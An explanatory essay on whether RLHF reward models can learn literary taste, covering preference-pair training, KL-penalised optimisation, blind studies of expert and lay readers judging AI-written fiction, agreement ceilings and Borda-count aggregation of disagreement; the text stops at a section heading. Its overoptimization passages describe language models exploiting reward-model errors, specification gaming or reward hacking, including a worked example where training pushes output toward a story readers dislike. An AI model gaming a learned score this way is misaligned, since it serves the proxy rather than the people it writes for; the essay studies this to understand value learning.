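# Whether Reward Models Can Learn Aesthetic Taste, and What Their Failures Reveal About Value Learning

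## How reward models are trained, and what learning taste would mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text. It is trained on records of which texts people chose over others. People cannot score every draft that a language model produces during training, so developers use the reward model as a stand-in for human readers and adjust the language model until its drafts earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to write down what a good answer is.

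Creative writing is a hard case for this method. A program can check the answer to a sum but has no correct answer to check a story against, and two good stories for the same prompt may have almost nothing in common. Readers disagree about which stories are good, and much of what makes prose good is hard to put into words. If a reward model can still learn taste, that is some reason to hope that AI systems can learn other things people care about but cannot easily specify.

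### One preference pair

Take the prompt "Begin a story about a woman who inherits a house" and two openings.

A: "The house came with eleven keys and nine locks, and my aunt's lawyer would not discuss the difference."

B: "When Margaret first saw the old house on the hill, she felt a strange chill, as if it had been waiting for her all along."

When a reader chooses opening A, the prompt, the two openings and the choice make up a preference pair. The pair doesn't include the reader's reason or how strongly they felt. Some developers collect ratings on a scale, but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce these to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In the standard set-up, the reward model also gets no information about who the reader was.

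To learn from such a record, developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of choosing one text over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of opening A, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

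Since only differences count, adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the predicted choices or the trained language model. If a sonnet scores 4 and a ghost story written for a different prompt scores 2, those scores therefore can't be compared. The formula also places all texts for a prompt on a single scale. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the formula predicts that readers will choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a group of readers that usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

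Training then means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the developers compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The formula then gives A a 43% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.85. Training changes the model's parameters so that A's score rises relative to B's. The strength of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome, here 57%. Once A leads by one point, the loss falls to 0.31 and that probability to 27%. At a lead of three points, the probability is about 5%, so pairs the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little to training.

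The same parameters score every pair in the collection, often tens of thousands of pairs, so A gets its higher score from features it shares with other chosen texts. The feature might be the unexplained gap between keys and locks. It might also be A's shorter length, if shorter openings happened to win more often in the collection. The loss doesn't distinguish a good reason for a choice from a feature that happens to accompany it.

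### Three kinds of scorer

To build a classic reward model, developers start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single score, which is the reward model's only output. The model scores each text separately, and the formula above compares the scores.

A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. For the pair above, it might write that A raises a question while B relies on a stock scene, and then output "A". Developers train it on preference data, as they do a numerical reward model. The term's meaning is not quite settled. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses it both for a model that reasons first and for one that outputs only the letter of the winning story.

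An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or grade texts, with no special training for the task. The prompt might include instructions to weigh creativity and detail and to ignore length. Lambert groups judges with generative reward models, which is reasonable for engineering purposes because both produce their judgments as text. The difference matters more for the study of taste, because nobody has fitted the judge to particular readers' choices, so any taste it shows comes from its general training and the prompt. Judges also tend to favor a text because of its position, so Fein and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

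Scorers of all these kinds do two jobs, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. The first is to give a numerical score to a single response to a request, which can be used for training. The second is to pick the better of two responses, and researchers add up these picks into win rates when they compare language models. If a scorer only picks winners, its picks have to be converted into scores before it can do the first job, for example by counting how many rival drafts each draft beats.

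### From scores to a new writing model

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model to score well, but they also charge it for changing. The quantity to be maximized is:

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, y is a text, π is the language model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy made before reward training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over texts that the trained model writes. It is zero when the models behave identically, and it grows when the trained model often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

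According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is used because a language model trained on the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the language model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it guards against mode collapse, in which output concentrates on a few high-scoring texts.

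This maximization has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in the following form, leaving out the prompt:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The equation multiplies the probability that the reference model gave each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Developers cannot compute this directly, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible text. Instead, they approximate the result by repeatedly sampling drafts, scoring them and adjusting the language model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for r and trained the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

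The optimal model's output depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model writes openings A and B equally often, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the optimal model writes A 2.72 times as often as B, a split of 73 to 27, which matches the split the scores predict among readers. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so the optimal model almost never writes B, even though the scores still predict that more than a quarter of readers would choose it.

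### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen text the higher score. Suppose a model scores four new pairs, and the chosen text leads by 2.0, 0.1 and 1.5 in three of them and trails by 0.2 in the fourth. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The lead of 0.1 counts as much as the lead of 2.0 because accuracy depends only on which text scores higher. A model can't always reach 100%, because readers disagree. If 73% of readers choose the same text in every pair, a model that always scores that text higher will match a randomly picked reader 73% of the time, and no model can do better.

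Kappa measures agreement between raters, after a correction for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors judge the same 20 pairs of texts and choose the same text in 14 of them, so they agree 70% of the time. If each had tossed a coin, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) points out that kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one whenever chance agreement is 50%.

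The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If the same editors were deciding which submissions to publish and each rejected 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (both rejecting 81% and both accepting 1%). If they in fact agree on 85%, kappa is only about 0.17, although 85% sounds like near-consensus. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, covers two raters. For larger panels, researchers commonly use Fleiss' kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) explains that Fleiss' kappa is calculated from the proportion of rater pairs that agree on each item.

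### What "learning taste" can mean

People who say a model has learned taste may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest meaning of learning taste is predicting what a given group of readers will choose. *LitBench* is built for this. Fein and colleagues took pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in reply to prompts and vote on them, and counted the story with more upvotes as the chosen one. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote counts were close. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that it could not have won just by being visible for longer. A scorer that does well on these pairs has learned something about what that forum's voters prefer, whether or not those voters have good taste.

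A more demanding claim is that a scorer predicts what trained readers will choose. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a dataset of such choices. Eleven annotators, recruited for their experience in judging creative content, took an eight-hour course and then graded texts from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative and fit for publication). A pair of texts entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the grades differed by at least one point. Eight hours of training is not enough to make someone an editor, and the filter removes the closest calls, where taste arguably matters most. Still, these labels record a different judgment from forum votes. To the extent that trained readers and forum voters want different things, a single scorer cannot satisfy both.

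The last achievement is a score that still tracks quality after a language model has been trained against it. RLHF needs this, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not establish it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that during training, a reward model scores only the current language model's own output. If that output, which training deliberately changes, differs substantially from the benchmark texts, the measured accuracy may mislead.

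The danger at this stage is overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines this as a regime in which pushing the learned score higher makes the true, or "gold", reward fall. In the paper's set-up, nobody observes the gold reward directly, and the experiments use a much larger reward model in its place. For stories, the equivalent check is to give the trained model's output to new readers, but someone must still choose those readers and so decide whose taste counts.

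Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the language model does get better at earning the score, but the score is not quite the right target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classifies the problem as a special case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking.

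A reward model can predict a group's choices well and still fail when a language model is trained against it. Suppose that once in 10,000 drafts the reference model writes a story whose narrator keeps announcing that the reader is in tears. Readers dislike it, but the reward model mistakenly scores it five points above all other drafts, which score alike. In a test on pairs of ordinary drafts, such a story appears in about one pair in 5,000, so the mistake hardly changes the measured accuracy. If the language model is then trained against this score with β at 0.5, the formula for the optimal model weights the bad story by e^(5/0.5), or about 22,000, relative to other drafts, and stories of this kind make up roughly 69% of the optimal model's output. The accuracy test misses this problem because it averages over typical texts, while training favors whatever scores highest, including texts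 too rare to have been tested.

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still improve the language model arbitrarily slowly, as Razin and colleagues prove in a simplified setting. This happens when the drafts the language model is likely to write all receive nearly the same score, so the differences are too small to guide training effectively.

### From taste to values

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or behavior, so that an AI system can act on it. For example, an assistant that manages someone's calendar might notice that its user declines every meeting after five o'clock and infer that the user wants evenings with the family. But the user may just dislike driving in the dark, in which case an evening video call might be fine. Training a reward model is one form of value learning, in which the choices are preference pairs and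 the inferred value is a score. Lambert notes that researchers first proposed reward models in their modern form as a tool for studying how to align AI with human values.

Some of what an AI system would have to learn this way is coarse. If a woman asks for help forging her dying father's signature, law and common morality settle the matter. A fine-grained ethical preference is a judgment between options that are all permissible or all defensible, where no widely accepted rule settles the choice. Suppose the same woman has lawfully sold the family house and asks whether to tell her father. The system could advise her to tell him, because he has always wanted to hear things plainly, or to leave it unsaid unless he asks. Thoughtful people would disagree about which reply is better, and many would find it hard to say exactly why they preferred one.

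Developers can put the two replies into a preference pair and train on it with the same loss they used for the two story openings. Whether a failure with taste predicts a similar failure with ethics depends on its cause. If it comes from the method, either because a pair records so little or because training against a learned score puts pressure on that score, it should appear wherever developers use the method. If it comes from something peculiar to taste, it is a much weaker predictor. For instance, people may be able to give and defend reasons for their ethical judgments in a way that they can't for why they like a sentence.

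## What expert and lay readers prefer, and how far they agree

A developer training a reward model for fiction has to decide whose choices to collect, and the decision matters if trained writers and ordinary readers prefer different texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two groups' choices on the same pairs of passages and found that they can differ greatly. The paper is mainly about copyright law, but its experiment is also good evidence about taste because hundreds of people judged the same short texts without knowing who or what had written them.

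### Fifty authors, imitated by writers and by AI

The researchers chose 50 admired authors, from Virginia Woolf and Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang and Sally Rooney. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. For each author, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a passage the author had written. The writer then wrote a new version of that passage in the author's voice, in up to 450 words. Writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human passages.

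For the prompted AI passages, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers. For the fine-tuned passages, they bought the e-books of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. The training data left out the passage that the copy would later have to imitate.

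These models all date from 2024, so the prompting results show how readers received the ordinary output of that year's models. These results are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do with a prompt.

Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose the better-written one. In separate trials, judges also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers also served as expert judges, but none judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited online. Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair, making 10,920 judgments in total.

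### The experts changed sides

Experts strongly preferred human passages to prompted AI passages, while lay readers mildly preferred the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. These are the results for writing quality:

| Readers | AI passages | Odds ratio for AI | Share of choices won by AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Prompted | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Lay | Prompted | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
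| Expert | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Lay | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. Each one divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that a reader picks the human passage. Since one passage wins whenever the other loses, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 5.42 therefore means that AI won about 2.3 comparisons for every one it lost, which is the 70% in the table. (The researchers report the percentages for fine-tuning; those for prompting follow from the odds ratios.)

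The experts' preference for fine-tuned AI is real but small. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which means AI wins between 52% and 63% of the time. The change was much larger for closeness to the author's style, where the experts' odds ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16 and the lay readers' rose from 1.06, nearly an even split, to 16.65.

Part of the explanation seems to be that experts disliked certain habits of AI prose and fine-tuning removed them. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI-written, while lay readers showed little of this aversion. The density of clichés statistically accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and experts' choices among prompted passages, and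 for almost none of it after fine-tuning. This fits the theory that bad taste consists largely of overused tricks, but it leaves most of the experts' aversion unexplained.

The fine-tuning result also rests on less material than the number of judgments suggests. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of that author. A short imitation tests how well the writer can reproduce a voice, and a reader who prefers 400 words of imitation Atwood might still not finish a whole novel written that way.

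*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) covers the same writers, authors and models, but with an earlier, smaller panel of 131 lay judges. Five lay judges and three experts voted on each pair, and the majority in each group decided that group's preference. By this count, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs. That is higher than the share of individual expert choices because a two-to-one vote counts as a full win. After fine-tuning, the difference between experts and the smaller lay panel was no longer statistically significant, but the larger panel shows that lay readers still favored fine-tuned AI by a wider margin than experts did.

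### How general is the lay preference for AI?

Lay readers had already preferred AI writing in earlier experiments with weaker models. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They used the first poems it produced rather than selecting the best. Non-experts did slightly worse than chance at telling the AI poems from the human ones, and a separate group rated the AI poems higher on overall quality. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

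Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found something similar for stories in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In the preprint's first study, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually had. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives 1,682 participants for the published version and mentions six stories. With so few stories, the results depend a good deal on which human ones the researchers used.

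In two further studies, 905 people read a story of each kind and tried to tell them apart, but did no better than guessing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that accuracy in the published version was roughly 40% in one experiment and 52% in another. Experience with AI helped people tell the stories apart, but familiarity with fiction did not.

Other comparisons are less favorable to AI. Appel, Malecki and colleagues compared ChatGPT's stories with stories by 100 students, none of them professional writers. The 380 readers found both sets equally entertaining but felt less drawn into the AI stories, which the researchers attribute to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. Whether readers prefer AI stories can therefore depend on what researchers ask them.

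Whether readers prefer AI or human writing may also depend on length. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal blind poll on eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by well-known fantasy authors including Robin Hobb. Readers preferred the AI stories, as PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported. Lawrence (2025) pointed out that his voters prefer books to short stories, and predicted that humans would win easily with novellas of 20,000 words. Nobody has tested that prediction in a comparable blind poll, and AI models have improved a lot since he made it.

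The size of the lay preference is also uncertain. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. The quiz-takers were self-selected, but their result is close to the mild lay preference for prompted AI in the experiment.

The blind tests all hide whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and outside the laboratory that information affects readers' choices. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes an experiment in which 556 people judged rewritten texts for style. They rated the same text differently depending on whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI. Raters who supply preference pairs may form beliefs about authorship without any label. If a rater marks a story down because they suspect a machine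 wrote it, that suspicion is hidden context that affects the choice but doesn't appear in the data.

### What low agreement means

Experts and lay readers differed even more in how much they agreed among themselves. The kappas and shares in the table imply that, after fine-tuning, two experts judging the same pair would agree about 84% of the time, and two lay readers about 63%. The lay readers' agreement comes mostly from a shared tendency to pick AI. If each had picked AI at random 70% of the time, they would still have agreed on 58% of pairs.

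The low kappa among lay readers is compatible with a clear preference as a group. If every lay reader rolled a ten-sided die for each pair and chose AI on any number from one to seven, AI would reliably win about 70% of the comparisons, and kappa would be zero. The low kappa shows that lay readers barely agreed about which AI passages were better than the human passages they were paired with. One reader's choice is therefore a poor predictor of another's, which limits how accurate a reward model trained on such choices can be.

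The experts' 58% preference for fine-tuned AI, by contrast, combines many fairly clear verdicts in both directions. Their kappa of 0.67 shows that they mostly agreed about which pairs AI had won and which it had lost. A reward model can learn more from judgments like these, even though the overall result was closer to a tie. The rise in the experts' kappa from 0.41 in the prompted comparison is harder to interpret, because the two comparisons used different passages and partly different authors.

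A low kappa also doesn't show why people disagree. Two lay readers may have stable but different tastes, or each may choose differently on another day. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had AI write their explanations, so carelessness is unlikely to be the only cause. To distinguish stable tastes from passing ones, researchers need the same person to judge the same thing more than once.

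Psychologists have done this with pictures. Johannes Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?*, had people rate the attractiveness of faces repeatedly. He then divided the repeatable part of their ratings into shared taste and private taste. In simplified form, the private share is:

private share = V(person × face) / (V(face) + V(person × face))

V(face) is the variance in the ratings that comes from some faces being more attractive to people in general. V(person × face) is the variance from particular people consistently liking particular faces more or less than others do. The private share would be 0 if everyone agreed, and 1 if the faces were equally attractive on average but each person had firm favorites. Hönekopp found that private and shared taste mattered about equally.

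Edward Vessel and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, found that people's tastes agreed more for images of faces and natural landscapes than for images of buildings and works of art. The researchers suggest that faces and landscapes matter to most people in similar ways, while responses to artifacts draw more on personal experience.

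Prose is an artifact in this sense, so low agreement among lay readers is roughly what one would expect. But ratings of pictures can't show how much of the disagreement about prose is private taste and how much is whim. The distinction matters in practice because a scorer with enough information about a reader could in principle predict private taste, but not whim.

### The reasons judges gave

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly praised writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or powerful but seldom said what made it so. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although he is famous for very long sentences.

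Experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to lay readers' 79, and pointed more often to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, how images conveyed a theme, and whether the tone was justified. Sometimes the two groups noticed the same feature but disagreed about whether it was a strength. In one pair of passages, an expert praised one for its idiosyncratic narrator, whose internet slang suited the character. A lay judge had to reread that passage and preferred the other for its simpler language.

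The experts' reasons also overlapped. Two of them faulted the same imitation of Annie Ernaux for spelling out class differences that the scene already made plain. Two others singled out the same comparison with a blue enamel pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the overlap, so we can't tell from them how common it was. Still, the examples make it more plausible that the experts' kappa was higher because they noticed the same things in the text.

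Weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them which passages AI had written. Several lost confidence in their judgment. One had assumed a machine would never be capable of style. Another admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about choosing easier writing over something more original.

The interviews probably exaggerate how badly the experts had been fooled. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs in which AI had won. In ten, a judge had preferred AI to the writer's own passage, and in the other five, the writer had preferred AI to a colleague's. Anyone might doubt their own judgment after seeing only those cases. Including some of the prompted passages that experts had soundly rejected would have given a fairer picture.

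Even so, the admission about readability suggests that a quick choice between two short passages may not reflect the standards the same person would defend on reflection. This is a problem for preference data because a reward model trained on that choice learns whatever drove it at the time. Some experts, however, stood by what they had seen. One described the AI as a competent writer, at least line by line, that was sometimes funny and understood irony. The discovery had changed that writer's belief about AI more than their standard for good prose.

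### Whose taste should count?

Experts and lay readers disagreed about prompted AI, so a developer who chooses raters also chooses a standard. David Hume made the classic case for experts in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepted that beauty depends on how people feel, but argued that some people are better able to perceive it. He illustrated this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom, which shows that both men were right.

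Hume thought that good judges combine this delicacy of perception with good sense, long practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He also allowed for innocent disagreement. A reader may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken either time.

The experiment gives Hume some support. Experts agreed with one another much more than lay readers did, and they could point to features of the text that others could check. The link between clichés and the experts' choices is a modest equivalent of the key in the barrel, because the measure of clichés doesn't depend on the experts' opinions. Their later dismay isn't a strong objection, because Hume asked judges to set aside prejudice for or against the author, and the blind comparison did this for them. One writer said afterwards that "you want to always be picking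 the person", and a blind test is meant to keep that wish from affecting the choice.

However, the 28 experts fall far short of Hume's ideal panel. They were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had mostly attended similar programs. Hume also thought a critic should read a work more than once, and he trusted most in admiration that lasted across ages and countries, which experts paid for batches of ten comparisons can't show.

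The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a much less flattering account of expertise in *Distinction* (1979), based largely on surveys of French people in the 1960s. He argued that taste follows social class, and that knowing how to appreciate the right things works as a kind of capital. Working-class respondents tended to judge a picture by its subject or its use, while those with more education discussed its form, a habit Bourdieu traced to schooling and freedom from economic pressure. On this view, experts agree because they have learned the same code, and presenting that code as simply good taste helps preserve the class hierarchy.

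The judges' reasons closely match this contrast. Lay judges wanted clarity and feeling, while experts talked about form. Some of the experts' standards have a traceable origin. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who describes "show, don't tell" as a slogan of American writing programs in the 1940s and 1950s. Two experts who independently object to over-explanation may have noticed a real flaw or may have learned the same rule, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone. One interviewee compared AI's homogenizing voice to the homogenizing effect of MFA programs.

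But the experiment doesn't show that class explains the difference. The researchers grouped judges by training, and the lay readers had all been to college, so the experiment didn't compare elite and working-class taste. The fine-tuning result also counts against a crude version of Bourdieu's view, on which experts like whatever sets them apart from the public, because experts judging blind came to share the lay readers' preference. The result doesn't rule out a subtler version, since the fine-tuned models were trained on celebrated authors' books and may have picked up the signals that writing programs teach people to admire. A better test would compare judges from different class backgrounds with the same literary training, or experts from different traditions, such as editors of literary and romance fiction.

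In *Why We Like Things*, a 2026 essay on the technology industry's fascination with taste, Nguyen accepts that taste is social but finds Bourdieu's account "oppressively jaded". Nguyen picked up a preference for cardamom pastries from a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home, not as a bid for status. The essay also describes how Josef Albers, who had studied at the Bauhaus design school, taught students to sharpen their perception by criticizing one another's work.

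Nguyen uses Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant to explain why such exchanges matter. Someone who calls a thing beautiful imagines how others would respond and hopes to persuade them, though no proof could compel them to agree. On this account, expertise comes partly from having to defend one's judgments. That would help explain why the MFA writers, who had spent years in such programs, agreed with each other more than strangers recruited online did. It also makes the higher kappa weaker evidence of better perception, because people who argue about books together may converge even when they are wrong.

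Nguyen's view also implies that a single recorded choice misses much of what taste involves. The judges explained their choices, but nobody replied, so discussion had no chance to change their minds before their choices were recorded. Researchers could test how much this matters by letting lay readers discuss a set of passages and then judge new ones. If the readers agreed with each other more and their preferences moved toward the experts', that would suggest part of the gap comes from practice in talking about prose. If they came to agree on a different preference, it would be harder to claim that the experts had simply seen what lay readers missed.

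## What a single score does with disagreement

A standard reward model gives a story the same score no matter who is reading it, so disagreement between readers limits how accurate the model can be. That limit can be calculated from kappa.

### The accuracy ceiling

A scorer that doesn't know who is judging can do no better than pick the text that most readers prefer. Let d be the majority's lead in a pair, so that a 70–30 split gives d = 0.4. Then:

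chance that the majority's pick matches one random reader = (1 + d) / 2

chance that two random readers agree = (1 + d²) / 2

For the 70–30 split these come to 70% and 58%. When choices are balanced, kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one, which over many pairs is the average of d². The average of d can never exceed the square root of the average of d², which gives the ceiling:

best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √κ) / 2

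If the majority has the same lead in every pair, a perfect scorer can reach at most about 64% accuracy with the lay readers' kappa of 0.08 for prompted AI passages, and about 82% with the experts' 0.41. If readers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy is (1 + κ) / 2, which is 54% for the lay readers and 70.5% for the experts.

The formula assumes that the readers being predicted come from the same group as those whose agreement was measured, that they judge independently, and that they choose each answer about equally often. The last assumption does not hold for lay readers after fine-tuning. Their kappa of 0.12 gives a ceiling of 67%, yet a scorer that always picked the AI passage would have been right 70% of the time. When one answer is more common, it is safer to calculate the ceiling from raw agreement as (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))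 / 2, which gives about 76% here. The same correction raises the ceilings for prompted passages to about 66% and 87%.

A model can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other, though researchers often treat agreement between two raters as the ceiling on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators and trained a model on their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35, close to the theoretical limit of √0.16, or 0.40. It did better because it learned the tendency behind the labels and added no noise of its own. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) arrives at a similar square-root ceiling for essay grades.

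A panel's average grade is easier to predict than one person's grade because individual quirks partly cancel out. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.571 for one annotator's grades, where 1 is perfect, and 0.802 on a related measure for the panel's average grades. Any report of a ceiling therefore needs to specify whether the target is a person or a panel.

The estimate also depends on whose votes go into it. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphics. They put the ceiling for imitating one designer at 74.1%, the average share of votes that the majority received, but each designer's own vote helps make up that majority. Five people tossing coins would produce an average majority share of about 69%, even though no one can predict a coin toss better than chance. The designers' votes imply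 that two of them agreed on 57.6% of pairs, which puts the ceiling at just under 70% for predicting a new designer and about 83% for predicting the majority verdict of five new designers.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity by estimating the ceiling from half the annotators and testing the model on the other half. It treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning of an error, such as leaked test labels, rather than as superhuman performance.

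### How pooled choices become one ranking

The ceiling limits how often a single score can be right, but we can't tell from it which stories will rank highest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) answers that question for data with hidden context, meaning influences on a choice that are missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, passing mood or instructions.

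They prove that a reward model trained on such data with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks texts by their Borda count, named after a well-known voting rule. A text's Borda count is its average chance of beating another text. Suppose 60% of readers rank a daring story A over a safe story B over a dull story C, while 40% rank B over C over A:

| Story | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
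| A (daring) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (safe) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (dull) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. This happens because the loss is smallest when the scores predict the recorded total number of wins for each text, even if they get individual pairs wrong. Scores of −0.31 for A, 0 for B and −1.55 for C match every total, but they predict that 58% of readers will choose B over A, when only 40% do.

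Training a language model on the scores then magnifies the error. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal model writes B about 21 times as often as A.

A beats B 60–40 and gets the higher score when the dull story, C, is left out. Adding C puts B ahead, because everyone prefers B to C, while 40% of readers prefer C to A. The order of two good stories can therefore depend on which weak drafts the developers happened to include. The theorem assumes unlimited data with all pairs compared equally often, so real reward models will follow the rule only approximately.

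B is nobody's last choice, so a developer might reasonably want it as a fair compromise for a story read aloud to a whole class. Someone choosing a story to read alone gains nothing from a compromise with strangers, but the standard loss applies the same voting rule in both cases.

Another option is to favor the story with the highest average value to readers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that reward training produces this ranking if readers' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every text. Daring stories probably violate that condition, because opinions about them vary more. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons. Suppose A is worth 10 to a 60% majority and nothing to the minority, while B is worth 2 to everyone. A's average is 6 and B's is 2. If A were worth 3 to the majority and B were worth 10 to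 the minority, the averages would be 1.8 and 5.2. In both cases the majority chooses A and the minority chooses B, so their choices don't show which story has the higher average.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who love A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. Paid raters may not care enough to try this, but members of an online community might if they knew their votes were training a model.

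### Noise, stable taste and change

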